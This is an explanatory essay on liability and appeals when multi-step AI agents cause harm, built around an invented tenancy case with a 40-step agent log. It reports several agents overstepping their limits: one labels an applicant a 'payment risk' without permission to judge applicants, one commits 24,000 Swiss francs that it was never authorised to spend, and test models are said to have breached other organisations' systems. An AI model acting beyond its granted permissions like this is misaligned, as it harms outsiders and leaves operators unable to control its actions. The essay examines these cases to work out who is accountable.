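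Causation is the hardest issue when a chain of actions led to the loss. English courts normally ask whether the claimant would probably have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken care, which means a chance above 50%. In the invented figures used earlier, the tenant would have had a 60% chance of getting the flat if only the debt record had been corrected, and a 50% chance if only the address had been. The data supplier's mistake therefore meets the test, but the letting agency's wrong address does not.

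With slightly different figures, neither would pass, and the problem of many hands would return. If correcting either mistake alone gave the tenant a 40% chance of keeping the flat, each company could truthfully say that the tenant would probably have lost it even without that company's mistake, although correcting both mistakes would have saved it.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts have dealt with similar problems. In medical malpractice cases, they often have to decide what would have happened to a patient who had received the right treatment. Herbosch thinks this is one of many ways AI is less disruptive than lawyers assume, and that tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) needs to be refined rather than replaced.

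English judges once awarded nothing to a boy whose doctors had deprived him of a 25% chance of recovering from a hip injury. But they will award a share of the loss when the outcome depended on what somebody else would have done. Here, the landlord decided who got the flat. If the tenant would have had a 60% chance of getting it without the data supplier's mistake, a court might award 60% of the £1,500 loss, or £900.

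The biggest obstacle in England is establishing a duty of care. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. In *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), a credit agency's file on a man still showed a bankruptcy order that a court had cancelled years before, and a bank turned him down. The Court of Appeal held that the agency owed him no duty of care in negligence, partly because data protection law already covered the accuracy of his data. The tenant's data supplier would certainly cite this case. The letting agency would find it a little harder to deny a duty, since it had taken the tenant's deposit, but it could argue that it worked for the landlord.

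Strict liability avoids arguments about reasonable care by making a company pay for harm even if it was careful. Thirty years ago, Nissenbaum recommended considering it for defective consumer software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts were unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts saw AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, and the standards for all of these are still developing. But Calo thinks negligence claims can push companies to be more careful, as they have in computer security.

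The issue became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing breached other organisations' systems. Stan reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) that nobody was sure who was liable.

### Liability for those who act on a company's behalf

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. The claimant has to prove that an employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong closely connected with their job. The claimant can then seek compensation from the employer instead of from the person nearest to the outcome. If an employee carelessly confirmed that the file should close, the letting agency would be liable.

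Software has no legal personality, so an AI agent can't commit a wrong for which somebody else is liable, as an employee can. The simplest solution is to treat whatever the agent did as the company's own act. A Canadian tribunal took this view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

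Companies are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, so the letting agency could accept responsibility for its own agent but not for the scheduling vendor's. This distinction will seem artificial to a tenant who dealt only with the agency.

Yao tries to adapt these rules to agents by asking who planned the harmful step:

| Who planned the step | Existing rule that Yao would apply | Who would usually be liable |
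|---|---|---|
| A human controlled every step | Ordinary rules on faulty products and warnings | The maker, if the tool was faulty |
| A human set the goal and the agent chose how to reach it | The control test, which separates employees from independent contractors | The developer or operator, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the step |
| The agent gave advice and a human followed it | Professional negligence and misrepresentation | Both, depending on what the human could have checked |
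| The agent replaced the human's goal with another | "Frolic and detour", for employees who abandon their duties | The developer, under strict product liability |

A single incident can include several of these, so Yao classifies the harmful step and not the whole incident. A court would use the log to answer four questions:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
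3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affects an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but a request for meetings doesn't authorise a payment of that size. Yao would assign responsibility first to whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit. If the man had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

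A similar conclusion applies to the "payment risk" note at step 14. The agent wrote it as a means of letting a flat, but had no permission to judge applicants. The developer or the letting agency should therefore be responsible for it, rather than the manager who gave the agent its task. The agent had permission to close the file at step 40, but doing so affected an outsider, so under Yao's proposed standard of care it should have asked for confirmation.

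Yao also sensibly suggests that a court could treat an incomplete or selective log as evidence of a defective design and make the company that controlled the log disprove the claim. But the framework is based on US law, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested it against real judgments.

The comparison with contractors could also help the letting agency avoid liability. A client who sets a contractor's goal but not the methods is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. If the agency rents its AI agent from a software company, it could argue that it only set the goal, and vaguer instructions would strengthen that argument. Yao partly prevents this by making operators liable for agents they deploy without limits. Still, the agency should have to answer to the tenant however it worded the task.

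The last row of the table has a similar problem. US courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. If a tenant proved that the agent had abandoned its task entirely, the operator might no longer be liable, and the developer might not be liable for a purely financial loss.

In the law of agency, a principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user, and the user can't see much of that influence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer has set up to favour shops that share their revenue. Lee argues that agency law has no proper category for such a developer, and proposes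 adapting existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty to its principal, to cover this situation.

This describes the letting agency's software fairly well. If the developer's default setting was to use the first address on file, the developer influenced step 31 more than anyone at the agency did. But a duty of loyalty would mostly protect the developer's customers, such as the agency, which might be happy with an agent that closed incomplete files as fast as possible.

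A more radical proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors, would impose legal duties on AI agents themselves, according to The Regulatory Review. Agents used for high-stakes work would have to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would help the people they work for. This might have prevented some of the harm to the tenant, but the tenant would still need a company to sue, because an AI agent has no money of its own to pay damages.

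### Blaming the AI: California's AB 316

California has made it harder for companies to use Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. The claimant still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was more at fault. If the tenant lived in Los Angeles, the letting agency couldn't defend itself by saying that its agent chose the address on its own, but it could still argue that the tenant lost the flat because of the debt record and that the data supplier is responsible.

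In a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that laws like AB 316 assume one developer, one operator and one agent. A coordinating agent may choose other companies' agents while it works, in which case no human picked the combination that caused the harm, and the operator may not even know which agents took part. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies is barred from blaming its software. That criticism seems a little harsh, since the law covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. But Srinivasan is right that the companies can still blame each other even if all of them are barred from blaming their software.

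Srinivasan would require companies to log every handoff between agents and to use agent identifiers that can be traced to a developer. Legislators would also have to choose a rule for dividing liability. They could make each company liable for all the harm, make each liable for its own share, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. A presumption would help claimants who can't reconstruct the chain of handoffs. For someone like the tenant, a presumption against the coordinating agent's operator would work better than one against its developer, because the tenant has dealt with the operator but has never heard of the developer.

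### Data protection damages

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation that causes them damage, including financial loss or distress, by breaking data protection law. The claimant has to prove that the organisation broke the law, that they suffered damage and that the breach caused the damage. They don't have to identify an automated decision or prove that the organisation was careless. The organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The UK has kept a version of this right.

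This claim suits the tenancy case because organisations must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The data supplier gave the letting agency a false record. If the tenant had already told the agency about their new address, the agency used out-of-date data at step 31. The second tenant, whose file had no fault except the lost letter, could also make this claim, which largely answers the worry that people have no rights when the software never assessed them. A tenant who forgot to tell the agency they had moved would have a much weaker claim.

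In 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company couldn't avoid liability just by blaming staff who hadn't followed instructions. The company had kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it. The same reasoning should apply when a company blames an AI agent for not following instructions.

A pension administrator posted the annual statements of hundreds of Sussex police officers to their old addresses. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), England's Court of Appeal held that the officers didn't need to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes, and that their claims didn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, although any fear of misuse had to be well-founded. So the letter to 12 Mill Lane might support a modest claim for distress even if the tenant would have lost the flat anyway.

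They would still have to prove that inaccurate data caused the £1,500 loss, and the length of the chain matters as much here as it does in negligence. The letting agency could say that the landlord preferred someone else, and the data supplier could say that the file closed because documents were missing, whatever the debt record contained. The man in *Smeaton* also lost his data protection claim, under an older law, after the court found that the credit agency had taken reasonable steps to keep its data accurate.

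Article 82 deals with outside companies better than employment law does. If the scheduling vendor only processed data on the letting agency's behalf, the tenant can hold the agency responsible for what the vendor did too.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by defining software as a product, including AI and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The new rules apply to products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

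In another hypothetical case, a household agent manages a family's heating. It gets the family's calendar from one company's agent and electricity prices from another's. It wrongly infers that the house is empty and turns off the heating for a week in January, and the pipes burst.

The family would have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive gives them a lot of help:

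- **Disclosure.** Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and to present it in an understandable way.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the agent was defective if a company fails to disclose that evidence, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
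- **Presumed cause.** If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof is still too difficult because of technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume the rest.

The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but a family whose only evidence is a wet carpet and a 40-step log is still much better off than it would be under negligence.

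They would also have several companies to choose from. The agent's manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or EU representative is liable too. A shop that can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked may have to pay compensation. A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, or builds one for its own use. The family normally have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, which company could be liable, so the months they spend finding out who runs the agent may not count against them.

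Srinivasan doubts that product law can treat another company's agent as a component if no human chose it. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. A manufacturer that approved the calendar company's agent in advance clearly authorised the connection. If the manufacturer's agent can hire any other agent it finds online, the family would argue that the manufacturer had consented to all of them. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as consent.

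American courts are usually stricter about manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design, than about design defects. Herbosch's main suggestion for product law is to count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that a developer couldn't excuse it by showing that it had designed the system carefully. This change is unnecessary under the EU rules, where the only test is whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

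The directive covers damage to property, the loss or corruption of private data, and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the tenant's deposit or hotel bill. The debt record itself is not a product. BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, notes that Germany's bill excludes the mere content of digital files. The supplier's matching software is a product, but the directive still wouldn't cover the tenant's loss.

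The same gap affects people who use agents themselves. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the directive, but this only protects customers against losses the directive covers.

National laws are also behind schedule. All 27 EU countries must adopt the directive's rules by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in November (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). If a country is late, people generally can't rely on the directive itself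 against a private company and have to use the old national rules in the meantime.

The new laws will also vary by country. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden plan to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, though EU law may not allow them to. In the UK, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains.

Agents already in use generally stay under the old law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises that a later substantial modification or update may bring a product under the new law. Developers often replace the models inside their agents, so the new law could soon apply to many agents already in use.

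The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in ordinary national claims, including some for financial loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), wants a new attempt, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. Existing rules already cover exploding chargers, so a lost tenancy would better support the case for a new law.

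### The claims against each company

| Company | Tenant's best claim | Its likely reply | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agency | Data protection: it relied on a false debt record and used an old address | The debt record came from someone else, and no documents arrived | Good, if the tenant had given it the new address |
| Data supplier | Data protection: it supplied another person's debt as the tenant's | It took reasonable steps, and the missing documents closed the file | Fair |
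| Scheduling vendor | Data protection, if it used the "payment risk" note without instructions to do so | Somebody had to have the last slot | Poor |
| Developer of the letting agency's agent | Possibly negligence, if a default setting caused the address mistake | It never dealt with the tenant and didn't control their data | Very poor |

The letting agency is the best defendant partly because it made more than one mistake. The wrong address alone fell just short of a probable cause. But if the agency should also have checked the debt before writing "payment risk", the right comparison is with an agency that made neither mistake. On the invented figures, the tenant would then certainly have got the flat. Considering a company's mistakes together seems fairer than letting it defend each one separately.

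The data supplier's position depends on how its software matches people. If the software used only a name and date of birth, the supplier will struggle to show that it took reasonable care with something as damaging as a debt. The stranger may also have a claim against the supplier for giving their financial details to a letting agency they had never contacted, but would have to show that this harmed them.

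If the vendor gave out the slots in order of application, it broke no duty and the tenant shouldn't pursue it. If it had moved the tenant to the back of the queue on its own initiative because of the note, it would have gone beyond the agency's instructions and become liable itself.

The developer is the hardest to hold liable. If it only sold the software, it never handled the tenant's data, so the tenant can't claim against it under Article 82, and purely financial loss is usually hard to recover in negligence. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise identifies model developers as the main gap in liability for agents. The letting agency can still claim against its developer under their contract, unless it excludes such claims. The tenant therefore needs to hold the agency liable first, even if the developer's setting was the real cause.

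### Who pays the £1,500

The earlier calculation attributed 55% of the loss to the debt record and 45% to the old address. If each company owed only its own share, the data supplier would owe the tenant £825 and the letting agency £675. If they are jointly and severally liable, each is liable for the whole loss, and the tenant can collect all £1,500 from either company, though not twice.

| What happens | Tenant receives if each company owes only its share | Tenant receives if each is liable for the whole loss |
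|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | £825 + £675 = £1,500 | £1,500 |
| The data supplier has gone bankrupt | £675 | £1,500 from the letting agency |
| The data supplier is abroad and ignores the claim | £675, unless the tenant can enforce a judgment there | £1,500 from the letting agency |
| The reviewer decides that the agency should have checked the debt | About £425 + £1,075 = £1,500 | £1,500 |

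The last row uses the shares worked out earlier for three steps instead of two. If each company owed only its share, the tenant would have to join any argument about whether the agency should have checked, and perhaps pay for an expert on rerunning AI agents. With joint liability, the tenant can leave that argument to the companies.

Once the letting agency has paid for the whole loss, it can ask a court in England to order others who are liable for the same damage to contribute. If the court accepted the 55% figure, the agency would get £825 back. The court might choose a different figure, because it has to divide the cost in a just and equitable way, considering how badly each company behaved as well as how far it caused the damage. The companies' contract may also determine how they split the loss.

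Joint liability applies most clearly when companies cause a single loss that cannot sensibly be divided, such as losing a flat. Under Article 82's version, each organisation responsible for damage from "the same processing" is liable for all of it. The data supplier might object that matching a debt and posting a letter are different processing. The tenant could reply that both were part of handling one application, or rely on the ordinary English rule for companies that cause the same damage. The EU's product liability rules also make companies jointly liable. A larger manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover its costs from a small software supplier, but the injured person can still claim from either.

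The standard complaint about joint liability is that it punishes whoever has money. A letting agency that was 45% responsible might have to pay all the damages only because its supplier went bankrupt. A company that was 5% responsible would have an even stronger complaint, and many US states have limited joint liability because of cases like this.

In the tenancy, though, somebody has to bear the risk that the data supplier can't pay. The letting agency chose the supplier, could have checked its finances and can insure against the loss, whereas the tenant didn't know the supplier existed. Joint liability also applies only to companies that are legally responsible in the first place, so a scheduling vendor that did nothing wrong would owe nothing, however much money it had.

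Requiring the letting agency to pay the tenant first also gives the agency a reason to keep better records, because it will need to prove what the data supplier sent before it can recover the £825.

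## Running an appeal when there are many actions and no decision

A court claim for £1,500 is slow and uncertain, so the tenant would probably start by asking the letting agency to look at the application again. The agency's staff know how to reconsider a refusal, but none of the 40 log entries is a refusal, and the tenant can say only that they didn't get the flat.

The agency can still run a fair appeal if it lets people complain about the outcome without naming a step, and has someone with real authority review the whole task. But few people appeal even ordinary refusals, so an operator that relies on complaints to find its agent's mistakes will miss most of them. Warning people before the agent does something hard to undo would often help them more than an appeal would.

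### The four safeguards applied to a trajectory

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations that take significant automated decisions to give people information about them, and to let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tenant and the agency could dispute whether the "payment risk" note at step 14 was such a decision. Settling that before every appeal would waste time, so it is simpler to offer all applicants the same review. This would also cover the second tenant, whose only problem was a lost letter.

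It is hard to decide when to tell applicants how to challenge what the agent did. The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to explain this when they provide a decision, but the agent provides nothing at step 14 and only closes a file at step 40. The agency could send a notice after every action. A large lettings company with 10,000 tasks a month and 40 actions in each would then send 400,000 notices a month, rather than 10,000 if it sent one per outcome. The applicant would get 40 messages in three days, would probably stop reading, and could miss the one reporting that the agency had just written to 12 Mill Lane. A sensible compromise is to report every outcome, plus the few actions that require something from the applicant.

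The ICO also wants the explanation to cover the factors that contributed to the decision, any profiling, and any influence from another company's data. The tenant would learn about the data supplier from that last item.

A borrower who is refused a loan can respond to the stated reason, but the tenant may be able to write only "I never heard back from you", and the agency has to accept that as a complaint. The tenant couldn't complete a form that requires the date of the decision. It would be better to show the tenant the main facts the agent relied on, such as their address, debts and missing documents, and ask which are wrong.

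The ICO expects human intervention to come from a trained reviewer who can see all the data the system used and has the authority to change the result. With an agent, the hard part is giving the reviewer enough authority. An employee who can only reopen files could reverse step 40, but the debt record and the note would remain, and the agent might treat the tenant the same way again. The reviewer also needs the power to correct the agent's memory and to make the data supplier and scheduling vendor check their own records. The agency would have to write the power over those companies into its contracts.

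The answer to a challenge may come too late, because the organisation has one to three months to respond and a landlord can let a flat to somebody else in days. US health insurance has a useful model, with a shorter deadline for urgent cases. In 2025, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance programme for older people, had 14 days to answer an ordinary request to approve treatment, but 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient (*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026, from the health policy research organisation KFF). These deadlines apply to first decisions rather than appeals, but a letting agency could copy the idea and do a quick check while the flat is still available.

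Organisations often struggle with these safeguards even when there is an obvious decision. The ICO studied recruitment software with more than 30 employers who volunteered. Mondaq reports that employers didn't consistently let candidates challenge automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, many said their software only supported human decisions, when often no human was meaningfully involved. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator probably handle these safeguards better than average.

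### What should the reviewer look at?

A reviewer could examine one action, the whole task, the outcome or a pattern across many people. Article 22C doesn't set a time limit for the person complaining, so the starting points below are suggestions.

| Unit of review | Who can trigger it | When time starts | What the reviewer reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, such as the letter at step 31 | Anyone who knows about the action | The day of the action | One log entry and the data behind it | Harm that builds up over several steps |
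| The whole task, all 40 steps | The applicant, or anyone with the reference number | The end of the task | The full trajectory | Mistakes from before the task, such as the data supplier mixing up two people |
| The outcome, the lost flat | Anyone who bears the effect | The day they learn of it | Whatever led to the effect, including other companies' records | Mistakes that haven't hurt the person yet |
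| The pattern across many people | The operator, a regulator or a campaign group | The most recent case | Statistics and a sample of tasks | The details of any one case |

Reviewing one action works for a passenger who knows that an agent cancelled their seat, but it works badly for the tenant, who doesn't know that step 31 happened. This kind of review would also let the agency defend each step in turn, and probably win most of those arguments, without considering whether the tenant should have lost the flat.

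Reviewing the whole task avoids this, but the operator decides where a task begins and ends. If the agency ran credit checks, viewings and documents as three separate tasks, a review of "the whole task" might cover only one of them.

Starting from the outcome solves that problem, but it can leave mistakes uncorrected. If the tenant had got the flat despite the debt record, they would have had no outcome to contest, and the next landlord could still have found the record.

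Patterns are easy to overlook because each person sees only their own case. Suppose the agent uses an out-of-date address in 1% of 10,000 tasks a month, affecting 100 people. If only one of them complains, the problem looks like an isolated error to the company. Pi and colleagues found that public-interest groups sometimes take up harms too diffuse for individuals to pursue, by coordinating related cases, bringing class actions or going to regulators. These groups need evidence, and the operator has most of it.

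An operator can combine these options. A complaint about the outcome should open the appeal. The reviewer should then examine the whole task, correct each wrong action, and search for other people affected by the same mistake.

### *Morgan*: one wrong made of many acts

Employment law has dealt with a similar problem. Abner Morgan, a black employee of the US rail company Amtrak, said managers had harassed him and disciplined him more harshly because of his race. He had 300 days to file a discrimination charge, but some of the events were more than four years old. In its 2002 judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court separated his complaints into two kinds.

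All nine justices agreed that each "discrete act", such as a dismissal or a refusal to promote someone, has its own deadline for a claim, counted from the day it happens. An employee who misses the deadline can't recover anything for that act, but can still use it as background evidence.

The Court, by five votes to four, treated a hostile workplace differently. A hostile workplace develops over days or years, and a single incident may not be unlawful by itself, so the Court counted all the incidents as one unlawful practice. An employee who files in time after any of them can ask a court to consider the whole period. In one of the Court's examples, incidents happen on days 1 to 100, and the next happens on day 401. A charge filed then can cover all the incidents if the last one is related to the others.

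This is encouraging for someone harmed by an agent, because it shows that a legal system can recognise a wrong without requiring the victim to identify which small act did the damage. The courts decided whether Morgan's incidents belonged together by considering whether they were of the same type, happened fairly often and involved the same managers. The tenant's 40 steps were of many types and involved three companies, but they happened within three days and all concerned one application. Their shared task number is strong evidence that the steps belong together.

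The comparison is weaker in other ways. *Morgan* is about deadlines, and the law already prohibited hostile workplaces, but no law makes a badly handled application a wrong in itself. Racial hostility connected the incidents Morgan described, whereas a mistaken debt and an old address have little in common except the person they harmed. The letting agency could also argue that closing the file was a discrete act, like refusing to hire someone, but that would matter little here because a tenant who complained within a few weeks would be in time for every step.

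*Morgan* would matter more for agents that deal with the same person for a long time. An agent that manages repairs for a landlord might move one tenant's requests to the back of the queue 30 times in 14 months. If each delay had its own six-month limit, a reviewer would consider about 13 of them and might find nothing serious. Under the *Morgan* approach, the reviewer would consider all 30.

Justice O'Connor, dissenting, would have treated each day in a hostile workplace as a separate occurrence and barred claims about the older days. She worried that an employee could wait ten years to complain, after evidence was lost and memories had faded. With agents, the evidence may disappear much sooner, because software deletes logs on a schedule. The majority replied that an employer has a defence if the employee delayed unreasonably and the delay harmed the employer. Operators should have a similar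 defence, except where the person delayed because nobody told them that an agent had acted.

Six months from learning of the outcome would be a reasonable limit for filing most complaints. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a six-month window for most disputes at the centre, an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions. An operator that allows six months for complaints and up to three for a review has to keep its logs for at least nine months, which is longer than the six-month minimum the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

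### How often do people appeal, and how often do they win?

Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. They show what happens when there is a clear refusal and an established way to appeal, but they don't separate refusals by software from refusals by people.

| Type of refusal | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests to approve treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
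| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, claims for payment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests to approve treatment, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, requests to approve treatment, 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, requests to approve treatment, 2025 | Not published | 43% |

The first row is from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and the second from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change.

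Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all refusals that were changed on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, it was about 9% in 2024. For claims under HealthCare.gov plans, it was about one in a thousand. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Some reversals may also have happened only because the patient later supplied a missing document, as the tenant would.

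People harmed by agents will probably appeal less often, since many won't know there is anything to appeal. But an operator shouldn't assume its first year of complaints is typical. According to RTÉ, Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

Many people appeal when it is easy to do so. The European Commission says users have challenged 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' own systems under the Digital Services Act, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The tenant can see less than these users, who can normally tell that a post has been removed.

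### What public documents say about challenging agents

An operator that wants to copy an existing appeals process for agents will find few examples. Shi and DiFranzo's audit covered 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical manuals and governance frameworks, all released since 2020. One researcher judged how clearly each document described various functions.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
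|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but only one document clearly described how to contest an action. It was a general design framework for AI, not a document about a working agent.

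The audit measures what the documents describe, not what operators do, and no second researcher independently checked the ratings. A complaints process is more likely to be in a company's terms of service than in a research paper. The selection also favoured technical detail, because each document had to show at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, such as tool access or permissions. This probably helped tools and traces score well. Even so, the 17 documents that weren't research papers showed a similar gap, with nine clearly describing traces and one describing a way to contest an action.

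Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single consequential action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. They argue that an operator can have a feature for every stage and still fail, because the features may apply to different actions. For example, a company might require approval for payments but let its agent close files without it.

The next table applies the seven stages to two steps in the tenancy, in a case where the letting agency kept a full record and gave the tenant a reference number.

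| Stage | Step 14: writing "payment risk" | Step 40: closing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: who authorised it? | Nobody, since the manager's authorisation didn't cover judging applicants | The lettings manager |
| Action: what changed? | Other agents could read the note | The tenant was no longer in the running |
| Trace: what evidence is there? | An entry that leads back to the debt record | An entry that shows the rule and the missing documents |
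| Checkpoint: where could someone have stopped it? | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Validation: who checked it independently? | Nobody asked the tenant about the debt | Nobody checked that the request had reached the tenant |
| Recovery: what could repair it? | Removing the note and rechecking the steps that used it | Reopening the file, if the flat is still free |
| Contestation: who can challenge it? | The tenant, once they have seen the log | The tenant, by quoting the reference number |

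Closing the file does well on the first three stages because it was authorised, the change was clear and the log was accurate. The problems begin at the checkpoint, which is roughly where Shi and DiFranzo's documents also become vague.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose which action to follow. An auditor who followed only step 40 would never learn that the agent had judged the tenant without permission. A reviewer should therefore begin with the last step and work back through the earlier steps it depended on.

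### Would approval beforehand be better?

Most people never appeal, which is a reason to put effort into stopping bad actions before they happen. Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting checkpoints just before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. Human approval of a payment, for example, protects people only if it comes before the agent sends the money. Unlike an appeal, approval beforehand also helps people who don't know that an agent is involved.

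US health insurers already run a system of approval before action, known as prior authorisation, in which a patient's doctor asks the insurer to agree to a treatment before it goes ahead. Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and approved more than 90% in full. But the process delays care. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said that their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. The high success rate on appeal also suggests that approval beforehand creates plenty of mistakes of its own.

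The comparison makes approval for agents look a little worse than it is. Insurers can save money by refusing treatment, and patients suffer when they have to wait. Waiting to close a file doesn't harm the tenant and delays the landlord by perhaps a day.

But approving everything would take a lot of staff time. Suppose that 7,000 of the lettings company's 10,000 monthly tasks end with a closed file and no home for the applicant, and that an employee works 150 hours a month. The times per case are guesses.

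| Type of check | Cases a month | Time per case | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 400,000 | 30 seconds | 22 |
| Approve every closure | 7,000 | 3 minutes | 2 to 3 |
| Review complaints, if 1% complain | 70 | 90 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| Review complaints, if 11.5% complain | 805 | 90 minutes | 8 |

Three minutes isn't long enough to discover that an address is out of date, so approving closures may be less useful than it looks. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that people who see constant approval prompts get tired and click through them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The ICO's experience with recruitment software is a reason to treat these reports with some caution.

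Introducing careful approval could also mean that a letting agency owes its applicants none of the four safeguards, because Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. The agency should still keep the appeal, because an approver knows only what is in the file, which may leave out something the tenant knows, such as that they have moved.

For the same reason, the most useful check in this case might have been a message to the tenant:

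*We are about to close your application because we haven't received your documents. If you didn't get our request, reply within 48 hours.*

Having the agent send this by email and text would cost almost nothing and reach the person most likely to notice the mistake. It wouldn't help the stranger whose debt is in the file, and some applicants would ignore it. The company would still want human approval for a few actions that are both serious and hard to reverse.

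That number can fall over time. Some US insurers have "gold card" programmes, which exempt doctors from needing approval if the insurer has approved, for example, at least 90% of their past requests. An operator could similarly stop requiring approval for a type of action that reviewers almost always accept. For closing files, 90% would be much too low, since it could mean 700 wrong closures a month. The operator should also restart its count of accepted actions whenever it changes the model, because the earlier count measured the old one.

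### A workable procedure

The letting agency could handle the tenant's complaint like this:

1. **Tell people about the outcome.** When a task ends badly for someone, the agency explains what happened, says that an agent handled it and gives a reference number, using more than one way of reaching them.
2. **Accept a complaint about the outcome.** The tenant writes that they never heard back. Anyone else the task affected can complain too, whether or not they applied for the flat.
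3. **Preserve and pause on the same day.** The agency stops all three companies from deleting the logs and asks the landlord to wait if they haven't signed a contract with someone else.
4. **Check the disputed facts within 72 hours.** The tenant sees the address and the debt, sends the dated email that gave their new address, and says that they never borrowed from that creditor.
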